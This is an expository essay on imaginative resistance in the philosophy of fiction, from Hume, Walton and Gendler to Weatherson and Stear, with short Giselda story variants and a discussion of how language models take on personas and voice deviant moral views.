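# Imaginative resistance as a guide to which deviant perspectives a language model should voice

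## What imaginative resistance is, and what it means for a model to voice a view

Imaginative resistance is the difficulty that people who are otherwise good at imagining have in accepting certain claims in fiction, especially moral ones. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), which imagines a story containing the line "In killing her baby, Giselda did the right thing; after all ..." Readers who have accepted dragons and time travel in stories tend not to accept that the killing was right, even in Giselda's world. Walton thought they would probably be appalled at whoever is telling the story.

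The reaction is odd because authors ordinarily decide what is true in their stories. If a novelist writes that a Scottish village appears and disappears every hundred years, then in that novel it does. In *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, Brian Weatherson (2004) gave the general rule that readers believe that what the author tells them is true in the fiction and, if they are playing along, imagine it along with the rest of the story. Philosophers use the term fictional truth for what is the case in the world of a story, as opposed to what a character or narrator says. Walton wondered why moral claims should be an exception to the rule. "There is science fiction; why not morality fiction?" He still doubted that fictional worlds ever differ from the real one in their moral principles, though he had learned not to rule out anything novelists might do.

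David Hume noticed something close to this in 1757, near the end of his essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, where he asked how far readers should make allowances for the habits of another age. He thought they should accept quaint customs, such as princesses fetching water from the spring. Mistaken theories do little harm to a poem either, since "a certain turn of thought or imagination" lets a reader enter into them. But vicious conduct disfigures a poem when it is described "without being marked with the proper characters of blame and disapprobation", and the missing blame is more of a problem than the cruelty. Hume wrote that approving what one has always condemned takes "a very violent effort", and he declined to make it: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". That sentence combines an inability with a refusal, and later philosophers have spent some thirty years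 trying to separate the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* entry traces the modern debate to a talk Richard Moran gave on art, imagination and resistance at the 1992 meeting of the American Society for Aesthetics, where Walton gave the commentary. Both published articles in 1994, and Moran's supplied the name "imaginative resistance". Moran's example was an altered *Macbeth* in which the facts of Duncan's murder stay the same, but the murder is unfortunate only because it disturbs Macbeth's sleep. Walton returned to Hume and separated several complaints that Hume had run together. One complaint is that a work promotes a vile view. Another is that it leads its audience to imagine holding such a view, without recommending it. A third is that its author tries to make the view true in the world of the story, as the Giselda sentence seems to do.

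### Four puzzles in one short story

Weatherson used a story called "Death on a Freeway" to show that the puzzle of imaginative resistance is at least four puzzles. Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of Interstate 95. Traffic backs up only a little more than usual, and passing drivers blame them. One driver, Craig, takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots the couple. Other people drive over the bodies, which slow a few cars down, and traffic mostly returns to its normal pace. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere out of everyone's way.

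Readers can follow all of this, ugly joke included, up to the last sentence. Four questions then arise:

- Why do readers not imagine that Craig acted rightly, when they imagined the shooting without trouble? This is the imaginative puzzle.
- Why can the author not make it true in the story that Craig acted rightly, when a word from the author was enough to put the gun in the glovebox? This is the fictionality puzzle.
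- Why does the sentence jar? Tamar Szabó Gendler, who has written on the problem since 2000, describes a "doubling of the narrator": the reader becomes aware of somebody making a claim and wants to answer "That's what you think". This is the phenomenological puzzle, "phenomenological" meaning that it concerns how the sentence feels to read.
- Why is the story worse for having that sentence in it? This is the aesthetic puzzle.

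The first two questions can have different answers. Walton pointed out that a person may object to imagining that Abraham Lincoln secretly traded in slaves, and may put down a novel for that reason, while recognising that in the novel he did. Stear (2015), in *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure*, gives the example of a reader who knows no quantum mechanics and may be unable to imagine a villain in two distant places at once, even though the villain is in both places in the story. So a reader's failure to imagine something does not by itself show that the author has failed to make it true in the story. With Giselda and Craig, both failures seem to occur together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments from 2014 in which the two reactions correlated.

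The kind of failure matters to anyone who writes on request, human or machine. If some readers are unwilling to imagine Lincoln as a slave trader, that may be a reason to warn them or to write for other readers. If Walton is right about Giselda, a warning would not help, because the author has attempted something that the sentence cannot achieve.

Imaginative resistance, unlike passing bafflement, persists after the reader has fully digested the work. Liao and Gendler, in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, contrast it with the response to a magical realist novel in which a character is born on a great tide of tears. The claim jars at first, but the reader works out what sort of world this is and carries on. Resistance can disappear, though, if the author changes the facts. Stear continued the Giselda story so that a "Patriarchy Party" has seized power and every girl faces a life of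 sexual slavery under the state. Giselda feels sick as she kills her child. Stear expects that most readers can now imagine that she did the right thing, however awful. The sentence about Giselda is unchanged, but the baby's sex now matters because of what awaits the girl. Readers had balked at the bare reason that a girl's life counts for nothing.

### Depicting evil, voicing it, and calling it good

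A morally deviant claim is a claim that something is right or good when the audience believes it is seriously wrong. Whether a claim is deviant therefore depends on the audience, as an example from Hume shows. He complained that two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, present religious hatred as a kind of heroism. Parisian audiences applauded the speeches that Hume thought disfigured the plays.

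Depicting wrongdoing involves no deviant claim. A novelist can describe a slave auction in detail and make it clear that it is an abomination, or say nothing and trust readers to see it. A novelist can also give the auctioneer a voice, with reasons, jokes and a view of himself as a respectable man. A character then believes that slavery is good, but whether he is right remains open. Walton allowed that the whole population of a fictional planet might approve of genocide, but he doubted that they could be right, even there. The fictionality puzzle arises only when the author tries to make it a fact of the story's world that the auction was just. Stear says explicitly that the same words do not raise the puzzle when they come from a character or an unreliable narrator, or when they are meant ironically.

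When a fiction presents a moral claim as fact, readers try hard to treat it as somebody's opinion. Walton wrote that words of praise and blame "cry out to be attached to a (possibly fictional) person". His example was a picture of an interracial couple walking arm in arm, titled "Shame!" A picture has no narrator, and titles often do settle what a picture shows, but Walton still refused to accept that the couple were doing anything shameful. He attributed the sentiment to the artist who chose the title, or to an imagined artist. This habit should worry anyone who publishes text by a language model, because if readers cannot find a character to hold responsible for a repugnant sentence, the nearest candidate is the model or the company that made it.

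The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defines a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice, explain and respond to things in a certain way. Somebody who has grasped a slaveholder's perspective can say what the slaveholder would make of a runaway, a sermon or a bad harvest, including cases that no source mentions. To voice a perspective is to speak for it from within, as a character, an advocate or an author. A third-person summary of what slaveholders believed conveys their claims and may explain them, but it does not voice their perspective. A frame is anything that shows the audience that the words are fiction, role-play or an assigned argument rather than the speaker's own view, such as a cast list or a debating society's coin toss.

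### How a model comes to have a character, and to play others

Language models can do this because of how developers train them. In the first phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue, and the documents include novels, speeches and arguments on web forums. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a model that had only been pre-trained the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to produce such a continuation, it has to model what Linda and David each want and believe. On their account, pre-training leaves a model able to simulate a vast range of characters, somewhat as an author can.

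To turn this into an assistant, developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. A second phase, post-training, adjusts the model to make those lines more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The result is the assistant personality that the model shows when no one has requested another role. Anthropic, the AI company that published this account, tells general readers that in an important sense they are talking to a character in an AI-generated story. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete this account is, because a model may have sources of agency outside the Assistant character.

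A model's default character, the Assistant, is one of many it can take on. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to play 275 roles, from editor to jester, and asked 240 questions designed to draw different answers from different personalities, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. They then compared the models' internal activity for each role. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the roles differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. Consultant and analyst were close to it, while ghost and hermit were far away. The same pattern held in all three models tested.

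Playing a role does not entirely remove a model's default character, the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of models' internal features, reports that an assigned persona adds an immersive state and its own content to an Assistant core, and that the Assistant can return while the persona is in place. Characters in stories the model writes lack that core. If this holds up, a model speaking *as* a slaveholder works differently internally from a model writing a novel *containing* one, even when the character's words are the same.

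Some of the difference between a model and a human actor also shows in behaviour. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the roles of characters from books and scripts, and compared the character's choice at each decision with the same model's choice without the persona. In three out of four cases, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. When the two diverged, the default was more cautious than the character's choice. This suggests that a model asked to play a ruthless character may play a milder one, though the study covered only choices of action within a plot, and a speech defending a view might come out differently.

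### One request, three answers

A history student might ask a model for a slaveholder's defence of slavery, as a planter might have delivered it in the 1850s. The model can adopt the perspective, which means voicing it as asked. The planter would speak in the first person, appeal to scripture and property rights, and compare his supposed kindness with the conditions of factory workers. The model would still be adopting the perspective if it added a heading with the speaker and date. Such a heading is a frame, which identifies whose words these are without rebutting them.

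The model can refuse, which means declining to voice the perspective. It might instead give a historian's summary of the arguments that slaveholders used, and for some essays that would serve the student better. The summary still counts as a refusal here because it describes the outlook from the outside.

Or the model can qualify the perspective by voicing it with a limit, a reply or a comment from outside it. It might follow the planter's speech with a reply from a man who had escaped from such a plantation, or with a note on which of the planter's factual claims were false. It might also leave out the racial abuse and keep the argument.

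Each answer has a drawback. A student may learn from the planter's speech how people who thought themselves decent defended an atrocity, which a summary conveys less well. But if someone copies the speech out of the conversation without its heading, it is a polished defence of slavery from a system that many people consult for advice. Attaching a reply reduces that danger, but it may also tell the student what to think before they have considered the argument.

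The debate about Giselda does not transfer directly to a model's choice of which views to voice. The student has asked for a character's speech, not for a fictional world in which slavery is right, so on Stear's test the request raises no fictionality puzzle. That alone defeats the argument that the model should balk because readers would. Moran and Camp offer a better starting point, since both think people also resist taking up an alien perspective, which a planter's speech certainly invites. But the philosophers were explaining how readers react, and the model is doing the writing. Its developers already have rules for role-play and assigned argument, so a theory of readers' reluctance is worth consulting only if it adds something to those rules. No published work appears to have turned imaginative resistance into a policy for language models. The case for doing so has to come from evidence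 about what readers learn from a repugnant view argued well, and about when they take the speaker to mean it.

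## Why some deviant claims cannot be made true in a story

Many philosophers think that readers balk at the Giselda sentence because they try to imagine that the killing was right and can't. Gendler called these accounts "cantian", and called accounts on which readers are unwilling to imagine it "wontian". Cantian accounts matter more to a writer because, according to several of them, whatever stops the reader from imagining the verdict also stops the author from making it true in the story.

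### Moral facts depend on other facts

Walton started from the idea that a wrong act is always wrong because of some other fact about it. Giselda's act is wrong because she deliberately killed a newborn child. Philosophers say that moral facts supervene on natural facts, meaning that two situations alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walton suspected that readers cannot imagine this dependence working differently from how they think it does, and perhaps cannot fully understand what that would mean. He was tentative about this, and Stear quotes his remark that which relations are like this, and why, "is still a mystery".

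The Patriarchy Party in Stear's continuation changes Giselda's circumstances but not the principles that connect circumstances to rightness. Holbo (2011), in *Morality Tales*, compares this kind of difference to that between a cube and a sphere on a slope, which move differently under the same physics. For the bare Giselda sentence to be true, the principles themselves would have to change. Holbo gives the example of an alternative history of the Second World War that differs from the real one only in that killing Jews is noble. Its author could protest that the book doesn't recommend killing Jews, just as a story about warp drive doesn't assert that ships can outrun light. Holbo expects people to hear this as "some strange sort of nonsense", and the puzzle is to explain why.

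Walton needs something more specific than impossibility to explain why some deviant claims cannot be made true in a story, because readers accept impossible things in other works. Two people who commented on Holbo's post more or less gave impossibility as the explanation, and Holbo replied that readers who think hobbits could not exist still enjoy *The Hobbit*. Stear adds the examples of time travellers who meddle in their parents' courtship and M. C. Escher's endlessly rising stairs, and Gendler has argued that readers can imagine even contradictory arithmetic. Stephen Yablo and Brian Weatherson each tried to find a more specific explanation.

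### Concepts that depend on the reader's own reactions

In Yablo's example, children on a treasure hunt have one more item to find, an oval. Sally grabs a five-fingered maple leaf, and according to the text, this is the oval they needed. The leaf is still not oval in the story, even though nothing moral is at stake.

Yablo's explanation rests on how the concept "oval" works. *Are There A Posteriori Conceptual Necessities?* quotes him as saying that a thing in some possible world is oval if its shape would strike *me* as egg-shaped, were I to see it with my sensibilities undisturbed. The reaction that counts is that of the person applying the word, here and now. A five-pointed leaf therefore isn't oval even if everybody in the story sees it as egg-shaped. Yablo calls such concepts "response-enabled", or "grokking" concepts.

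On this account, "right" works the same way. The author has told readers what Giselda did and why, and her act strikes them as wrong. Saying that it was right cannot change that. Walton had made a similar point with a knock-knock joke whose punchline is that a cow says "moo". An author who puts this joke in a story cannot make it funny by insisting that it was hilarious.

One difficulty is whose reactions count. If "right" depends on the reactions of whoever is reading, then for a reader who despises girls, Giselda did the right thing. Yablo requires that sensibilities be undisturbed, so he can reply that prejudice is a disturbance. But there is no agreed test for a moral sensibility comparable to an optician's test of eyesight.

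The leaf may also be a poor example of imaginative resistance. Altshuler and Maier (2022), in *Coping With Imaginative Resistance*, point out that the exclamation mark and the word "here" in the key sentence express Sally's excitement and position, while the past tense belongs to the narration. That mixture is typical of free indirect discourse, in which the narration shifts into a character's thoughts without quotation marks. Read this way, the leaf in the story is ordinary and Sally is wrong about it.

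### Weatherson's principle, applied to Craig

Weatherson thought the problem extended well beyond claims about morality and shape. In one of his stories, Peter sees his friend Sue run out of a bank with a sawn-off shotgun and a bag spilling money. He decides the robber was a shape-shifting alien who looked like Sue. The narrator adds that Peter had no evidence that such aliens existed, and that his belief was false but rational. In another story, Don Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is indistinguishable from an ordinary knife.

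Rationality, being a television and moral rightness have something in common. A belief is rational because of the evidence for it, an object is a television because of what it does, and an act is right because of what it involves. *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* calls concepts like these "higher-level", since whatever satisfies them does so in virtue of more fundamental facts. Weatherson's principle takes its name, Virtue, from the phrase "in virtue of" and has nothing to do with good character. It has two conditions and a consequence:

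- The claim *p* is of a kind that can be true only in virtue of lower-level facts.
- The story is about those lower-level facts.
- If both conditions hold, it must be true in the story that there is some true proposition *r* about those facts, and that *p* is true in virtue of *r*.

In "Death on a Freeway", let *p* be the claim that Craig did the right thing. It meets the first condition because a shooting can be right only if other facts make it right. It meets the second because the story describes the shooting, its motive and its results. So *p* is true in the story only if some *r* in the story makes it true. The candidates for *r* are that Jack and Jill were arguing in the fast lane, that the passing drivers blamed them for the traffic, and that the traffic went back to normal after they died. None of these makes it right to shoot two people, so *p* is not true in the story.

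The second condition usually gets too little attention. Readers of a fairy tale accept that a wise king once gave a just judgment because they are told nothing else about the case. If they were also told that the king blinded a witness for stammering, they would want to know what was just about that. An author who wants readers to accept a surprising verdict therefore does better to leave out the kind of detail that fills Weatherson's story.

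On Weatherson's account, as Stear reports it, authors can invent guns but not verdicts because they settle all the lower-level facts of their stories but are then no better placed than anyone else to say which concepts apply. Weatherson explains failures of imagination and failures of truth in the story slightly differently. Readers fail to imagine a claim when it breaks the "in virtue of" relations that they *believe* hold, while the claim fails to be true in the story when it breaks the relations that *really* hold. A reader with terrible moral views could therefore easily imagine that Craig acted rightly, but would be mistaken about the story. Anyone who doubts that there are moral facts can use only the explanation based on belief.

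### What happens in the reader

Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin, who prefer the term "imaginative blockage", look for the explanation in the way the mind is organised. On their model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, people keep beliefs in one store and imaginings in another, and some systems work on the contents of both. Reading the Giselda sentence then goes as follows:

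1. A mechanism called the inputter places "Giselda did the right thing" in the store of imaginings, because the reader has decided to go along with the story.
2. The moral judgment system processes what the story says about the killing and produces the opposite verdict.
3. Another mechanism, the updater, detects the conflict and cancels the sentence that the inputter has just put there.

The model assumes that the moral judgment system responds to an imagined killing much as it would to a real one, so an imagined infanticide draws condemnation too. Miyazono and Liao, in *The Cognitive Architecture of Imaginative Resistance*, trace this idea to Shaun Nichols, who argued that imagining and believing share a "single code". Someone who imagines turning a full cup upside down will then imagine that it is empty, just as someone who believed they had turned it over would infer that it was empty.

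Dragons cause no such conflict, since no mental system keeps producing the verdict that the story has no dragon. But Miyazono and Liao note that Weinberg and Meskin allow for exceptions. In some circumstances the mind can locally suspend either the input system or the relevant moral processes, and the reader then accepts a deviant claim. This fits experiments in which genre altered people's reactions. It also makes the inability much less absolute than it is in Weatherson's account. The model explains why a particular reader cannot accept a claim on a particular occasion, but leaves open whether the killing is right in Giselda's world.

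Bradford Skow's 2022 account explains the resistance in terms of evidence. Readers normally trust an author to tell them what is going on, but "After all, it was a girl" is strong evidence that Giselda acted wrongly, and nothing else in the story supports the opposite conclusion. The author's word does not outweigh that evidence, so the reader stops trusting it. Skow built on Derek Matravers's earlier proposal about a "break of trust" and offered his account as an alternative to Walton's and Weatherson's.

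Alvin, a character Stokes (2006) invented for a different purpose in *The Evaluative Character of Imaginative Resistance*, illustrates Skow's idea well. He is a time traveller of nearly 250 with skin the colour of hard-boiled egg yolk, eyes almost shut from congestion, and eleven teeth, all black. Readers believe all of this, and then the narrator adds that Alvin is very handsome. Stokes remarks that if a fashion magazine called such a man handsome, he would scoff at the writer's taste. The magazine's readers would still believe the writer about the number of teeth and would stop relying on the writer only for judgements about who is handsome.

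The obvious objection to Skow is that novelists make things up, and nobody needs evidence for what they make up. He could answer that the author invented the killing and its motive, but could not then also invent whether it was right. That answer sounds much like Weatherson's, so an evidence account probably has to rely on some version of the dependence view.

### Can more context rescue Giselda?

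All these theories consider the Giselda sentence without added context. In *Resisting imaginative resistance* (2005), Kathleen Stock argued that the sentence on its own makes too little sense to imagine. She called this "contingent incomprehensibility", meaning that readers happen not to think of a context in which the sentence would be true. The author can write such a context into the story, as Stear later did with the Patriarchy Party, or readers can supply one themselves. Other critics have blamed the short format. Miyazono and Liao quote Mary Mothersill, who held that to grasp a novel's moral content "you have to read the whole novel".

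Weatherson had published an answer the year before, writing that fictions carry an unspoken "That's all" clause. Nothing in "Death on a Freeway" rules out that Jack and Jill were about to shoot everyone and that Craig fired in self-defence, but anyone who imagines this is imagining a different story. By the same reasoning, Giselda's town has no slavery unless the text mentions or implies it, and her only reason for killing the baby is the one the text gives.

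Stear criticises both sides. Against Stock, he points out that almost anyone can think of something worse than death from which Giselda might be saving her child. Many readers know the situation from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, in which Sethe kills her small daughter to keep her from slave catchers. He compares the Giselda sentence with the riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", although the boy's father has just died. Once somebody realises that the surgeon is the boy's mother, the riddle never puzzles them again, but a reader who has just finished the version with slavery can return to the bare Giselda sentence and balk exactly as before.

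Stear shows, against Weatherson, that "That's all" cannot mean that readers may add nothing of their own. Suppose, for example, that Denise goes to bed feeling ill, and three days later her family "properly" buries her. Readers supply the fact that she died, which makes the burial proper. Sometimes they don't need to know what they are supplying. If a narrator says that Henry's death was not at all sad, they can assume that something about Henry explains why. If the clause means only that readers may not add whatever they please, it does not obviously prevent them from adding slavery to Giselda's town, and explaining why they can't add it to her story is as hard as the original puzzle.

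According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stear's own solution is that the puzzling sentences have grounds that are both inadequate and exhaustive. This seems right about Giselda. "After all, it was a girl" is a bad reason presented as a sufficient one, so a charitable reader has no gap to fill. Henry's narrator, by contrast, gives no reason.

### Giselda written three ways

The theories are easiest to compare on stories that share their closing words. Here is a bare version:

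> Giselda gave birth at dawn and drowned the baby before breakfast. She did the right thing. After all, it was a girl.

In the next version, enslavement is certain:

> The governor's men came to every birth in the valley. They left the boys and took the girls to the salt works, where the girls lived in chains for eleven or twelve years and then died. Nobody had ever got one out. Giselda heard horses on the road and drowned the baby before the men reached the door. She did the right thing. After all, it was a girl.

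And here the verdict is a narrator's creed:

> I have been midwife to this valley for thirty years, and I will tell you what I told the priest. A girl eats your bread until she is fifteen and then carries a dowry to another man's house. Giselda drowned hers before breakfast. She did the right thing; after all, it was a girl.

| Theory | Bare version | Certain enslavement | Midwife's creed |
|---|---|---|---|
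| Walton | Fails, because rightness would have to depend on different things | Succeeds, because only the circumstances are new | The midwife believes it and is wrong |
| Yablo | Fails, because the killing strikes readers as wrong | Succeeds if the killing strikes readers as right | The midwife's reaction does not decide what is right |
| Weatherson | Fails, because no fact in the story makes the act right | Succeeds if saving the girl from slavery makes it right | The story needs facts that make her a believer, and it has them |
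| Weinberg and Meskin | The updater cancels the verdict | The verdict stays if the moral system agrees | The moral system condemns the act and lets the report of her opinion stand |
| Skow | Readers stop trusting the author about the verdict | The evidence now favours the verdict | Readers stop trusting the midwife and go on trusting the author |
| Stock | Fails until somebody thinks of a context | Succeeds, because the author has supplied one | Her belief should be hard to understand unless her reasons supply a context |

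Some people will not accept that Giselda acted rightly even in the enslavement version, because they hold that killing an infant is wrong whatever the alternative. Cain Todd, whose argument Stear discusses, made this point about people for whom a "good murder" is a contradiction in terms. On Weatherson's theory, their conviction explains why they cannot imagine that she acted rightly, but whether she did in the story depends on whether they are correct.

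The midwife example counts most against Stock's account, and somewhat against Walton's. Readers understand the midwife. Her talk of bread and dowries explains how a person could come to think that way, without making the killing any less wrong. But if readers understand what she believes, then the sentence she uses to express it is comprehensible, and it is the same sentence they could not accept in the bare version. They still cannot accept it as *correct*. Stokes makes the same distinction between someone finding Alvin handsome and Alvin being handsome.

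Walton noticed that readers tend to treat such verdicts as somebody's opinion, so they may turn the bare version into something like the midwife's without any help. Altshuler and Maier suggest that readers attribute the verdict either to a character or to a narrator they invent. In "Death on a Freeway" the verdict can hardly be Craig's thought, since it calls him by name, so readers have to invent a narrator. The two linguists tested this idea in an exploratory online survey, asking people how far various claims were true in the worlds of twelve very short stories. In the story with the lowest acceptance, a girl poisons her father's fish, and the narrator calls it a "good thing" because he was annoying. No participant accepted that. For most stories, acceptance fell further when the text explicitly reported the claim as somebody's words or thoughts. Telling the story in the first person did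 not lower acceptance, which Altshuler and Maier take as a sign that readers had been imagining a narrator all along. They may be right, but the survey was too small to settle the question, with only 22 participants left after exclusions and six to eight reading each version.

### What a model can and cannot deliver

A language model can write all three versions, and the bare one takes the least work. On the cantian theories about fictional truth, however, writing the bare version does not make the killing right in Giselda's world. The model can give a user a character with the midwife's beliefs, just as it can give the history student the planter's speech, but no writer, however willing, can create a world in which the midwife is correct for the reasons she gives.

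People who ask for a world with different morals probably want something a story can provide. One commenter on Holbo's post mentioned C. J. Cherryh's *Foreigner* novels, about a society that routinely uses assassination but fights no wars, and whose members feel loyalty but not friendship. Holbo answered that such books show how an alien outlook can make sense to those who hold it. We ought to have some sympathy for these people if we met them in reality too, so the novels' morality does not depart from our own. A model can write that sort of book without conflicting with Weatherson's principle.

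If a user wants the midwife to be correct, the impossibility of making her so does not give a model a reason to refuse. If it did, the model would also have reason to refuse the oval leaf, the knife that is a television and handsome Alvin, and it would be absurd to decline to call Alvin handsome. Weatherson's principle treats Giselda's verdict and Alvin's alike, so if a model ought to refuse only Giselda's, the reason must be something that distinguishes them, such as how the words might affect a reader or what they suggest about the speaker. A user may also want the claim to fail. A satirist, for example, might choose the last line of "Death on a Freeway" because it jars.

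Philosophers who reject limits on what authors can make true in a story give no more support to refusal. *Imagination and the Permissive View of Fictional Truth* defends a "Principle of Poetic License", which allows fictions where a contradiction is true, or even where everything is true. Stock herself argued in 2017 that a story's content is exactly what its author intended readers to imagine, which would make Giselda's act right in the story after all. If they are correct, a model could make infanticide right within a story, but whether it should do so remains an open question.

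The theories are more useful as advice on how to write. If the user wants the verdict to be true in the story, the model should ask what would make it true, or invent circumstances that do. If the user wants the attitude expressed, the model should give it to a character. The survey offers slender evidence that "the midwife thought that Giselda did right" is safer than writing "I". If the user only wants to see what would follow from the claim, the model can suppose it and reason from there in a few plain paragraphs, without a story. Nils Franzén's *Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021) notes that people have no trouble *supposing* evaluative claims that an author could not make true in a story.

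Adding context can sometimes do harm, though. The salt works are in an invented valley, so they won't make anyone think worse of a real person. But in Holbo's alternative history, the bare claim that killing Jews is noble fails, and a writer who wanted it to succeed would have to invent facts that made the killing defensible, such as a secret plot by the victims against their neighbours. Antisemites have told that lie about actual Jews for centuries. Readers routinely learn facts about the real world from realistic novels, and they could come to believe this lie too. When a story concerns a real group, a model may therefore do less damage by leaving the moral verdict unsupported, or by giving it to a narrator whom readers can recognise as unreliable, than by inventing facts to support it.

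## Why people refuse to take up a deviant outlook

Someone can have no trouble understanding or even picturing what a pamphlet in praise of infanticide describes, and still put it down because they do not want to think that way. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, attributed the reaction to Giselda to this kind of reluctance. On her view, readers can imagine morally deviant worlds but are unwilling to. To defend this view, she first had to show that people can imagine impossible things.

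### The Tower of Goldbach

Gendler took her opponents to argue that nobody can imagine Giselda's act as right because it is conceptually impossible for it to be right. Walton has said that this misdescribes his view. Gendler answered with the story "The Tower of Goldbach". As Philosophy Talk's *The Possibility of Impossibility* retells it, mathematicians prove that every even number is the sum of two primes. Their pride angers God, who decrees that twelve will no longer be the sum of five and seven. He offers to relent if they can find twelve virtuous people. They find five in one village and seven in another, but they cannot put them together to make twelve.

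Readers follow this easily. Gendler argues that they attend to different parts of the story at different times, first the five and the seven, then the missing twelve. They imagine impossible things "in ways that disguise their conceptual impossibility". It also helps that the people and physical events in mathematically impossible stories are often easy to grasp, as Nolan points out in *Impossible Fictions Part I*.

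Xhignesse, in *Imagining Fictional Contradictions*, doubts that readers imagine the impossible sum. He thinks they have "passed the imaginative buck" by imagining a god who announces it and assuming that a god would know. If he is right, the story does not prove what Gendler wanted it to prove. But her opponents still have to explain why readers seem much less ready to do the same for Giselda, by imagining a god who announces that the killing was right. A divine decree is as poor a basis for arithmetic as it is for ethics, so something other than impossibility must explain the difference between the two stories. Gendler looked for it in what readers expect to take away from a story.

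### What readers carry into a story and out of it

Readers of a realistic novel about doctors in San Francisco assume that the city has its usual weather and that dropped scalpels fall. Gendler calls this importing. Readers also export, taking ideas from the novel into their view of the actual world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, a reader might learn that Graves' disease can inflame the eyes as well as overstimulate the thyroid, and believe it much as they would if a well-informed friend had told them. They might also reflect on the plot and conclude that romances at work get complicated.

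On Gendler's theory, readers balk when they feel they are being asked to export from a story "a way of looking at the actual world" that they do not want. In *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, Franzén sets out Gendler's two reasons why this happens with morality in particular. First, people often take moral claims to hold in every possible world if they hold at all, so they take the claim that killing a girl for being a girl is right in Giselda's town to imply that it is right everywhere. Second, real people disagree about morality, so a reader cannot assume that the author is only pretending, as they can with a novelist who writes about dragons.

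Gendler uses this to explain the "doubling of the narrator". The narrator, who has been reporting events in the story, seems to start recommending an opinion about girls, and readers respond to the recommendation.

She limited the theory to "non-distorting" fictions, in which most of what is true in the story is also true in reality. Nanay (2010), in *Imaginative Resistance and Conversational Implicature*, objects that many books are non-distorting only in parts. Boris Vian's *L'écume des jours* starts out realistic and gradually stops being so, and Julio Cortázar's *Rayuela* alternates between realistic and unrealistic. Readers also sometimes balk at claims in books that are openly fantastic.

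Gendler (2006), in *Imaginative Resistance Revisited*, recast the problem as one of "authoritative breakdown". Engaged readers usually imagine whatever an author asserts in the normal way, but sometimes they don't. According to Liao and Gendler, the revised theory grants that the classic cases involve an impossibility, for roughly the reasons Weatherson gave, but traces the impossibility to the reader's unwillingness. Similarly, a father may say that he can't leave his small son alone in the house. He is physically able to leave, but he won't consider it.

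Gendler's later work moved further from explaining resistance as deliberate refusal. In 2008 she introduced "alief", an automatic, habitual response to how things appear that people can have even when they know the appearance is unreal. Miyazono and Liao suggest that alief could explain the recoil from Giselda, though they note that Gendler has not spelled this out in print. Under that explanation, the recoil would be involuntary.

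### An author who seems not to cooperate

Nanay modeled his explanation of the jolt readers feel at the end of the Giselda sentence on ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice imagined two people discussing a friend who now works in a bank. One says that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The listener assumes that the speaker is being cooperative, so the remark about prison must be relevant. It would be relevant if the speaker thought the friend might be dishonest, so that is probably what the speaker means. To work this out, the listener has to stop thinking about the friend for a moment and think about the speaker.

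Nanay treats a story as a one-sided conversation in which readers expect the author to cooperate in some way. When they reach "after all, it was a girl", they think the author can't mean this and wonder whether it is a joke. Now they are thinking about the author, who is outside the story, and they stop engaging with the story.

This explains several otherwise odd cases. If a character called Bill says the same words to a character called Jane, readers wonder what is wrong with Bill, but their attention stays on the story because Bill is part of it. "The Tower of Goldbach" does not jar, because readers never ask whether Gendler can mean what she has written. Yablo's maple leaf does jar, because one sentence contradicts the one just before it. Films rarely produce the jolt, since the characters do nearly all the talking. Nanay's exception is the moment in Jean-Luc Godard's *Pierrot le fou*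 when a woman in a convertible turns, waves and explains that she is waving to the audience.

Franzén objects that a novel by a committed Nazi, who openly invites readers to imagine that Nazi values are true, would meet as much resistance as the Giselda example does, even though its author is being frank. One of Nanay's own examples supports this objection, since viewers may walk out of Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* even if no single scene jars. Nanay's account probably explains the jolt but not the refusal. The two can occur separately, since the oval leaf jolts readers who have no moral reason to refuse it.

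### Desires, values and feelings

Gregory Currie explains the refusal by dividing imagining into a part that resembles belief and a part that resembles desire. An actor playing Romeo in the last act imagines that Juliet is dead, which resembles believing it, and also imagines something that resembles wanting to be dead himself. Currie thinks people can imagine nearly anything they do not believe, but that the desire-like part depends on what they actually want. To imagine fully that Giselda was right, a reader would have to want such killings to happen, at least in imagination, and most readers have no real desire to base this on.

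Dustin Stokes noticed that the feeble knock-knock joke about the cow is a problem for Currie's appeal to desires. Readers refuse to imagine that the joke is hilarious, yet hardly anyone has a desire about how funny it is. Stokes appealed to values instead, and followed David Lewis in holding that to value something is to desire to desire it. Readers do not want to be people who want that joke to be funny, just as they do not want to be people who want girls dead. This account also fits Stokes's time traveller, Alvin.

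Philosophers usually class Currie and Stokes as wontians, but neither clearly describes a refusal. People cannot produce a desire at will, so a reader who lacks the desire seems unable to go along with the story, even if willing. Julia Driver, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places in neither camp, accepts that some readers are unwilling and that others currently lack the desires they would need. Audiences also want things in fiction that they would hate in life. Anyone who has hoped that the thieves in a film would get away with the money seems to have had an imagined desire without the real one.

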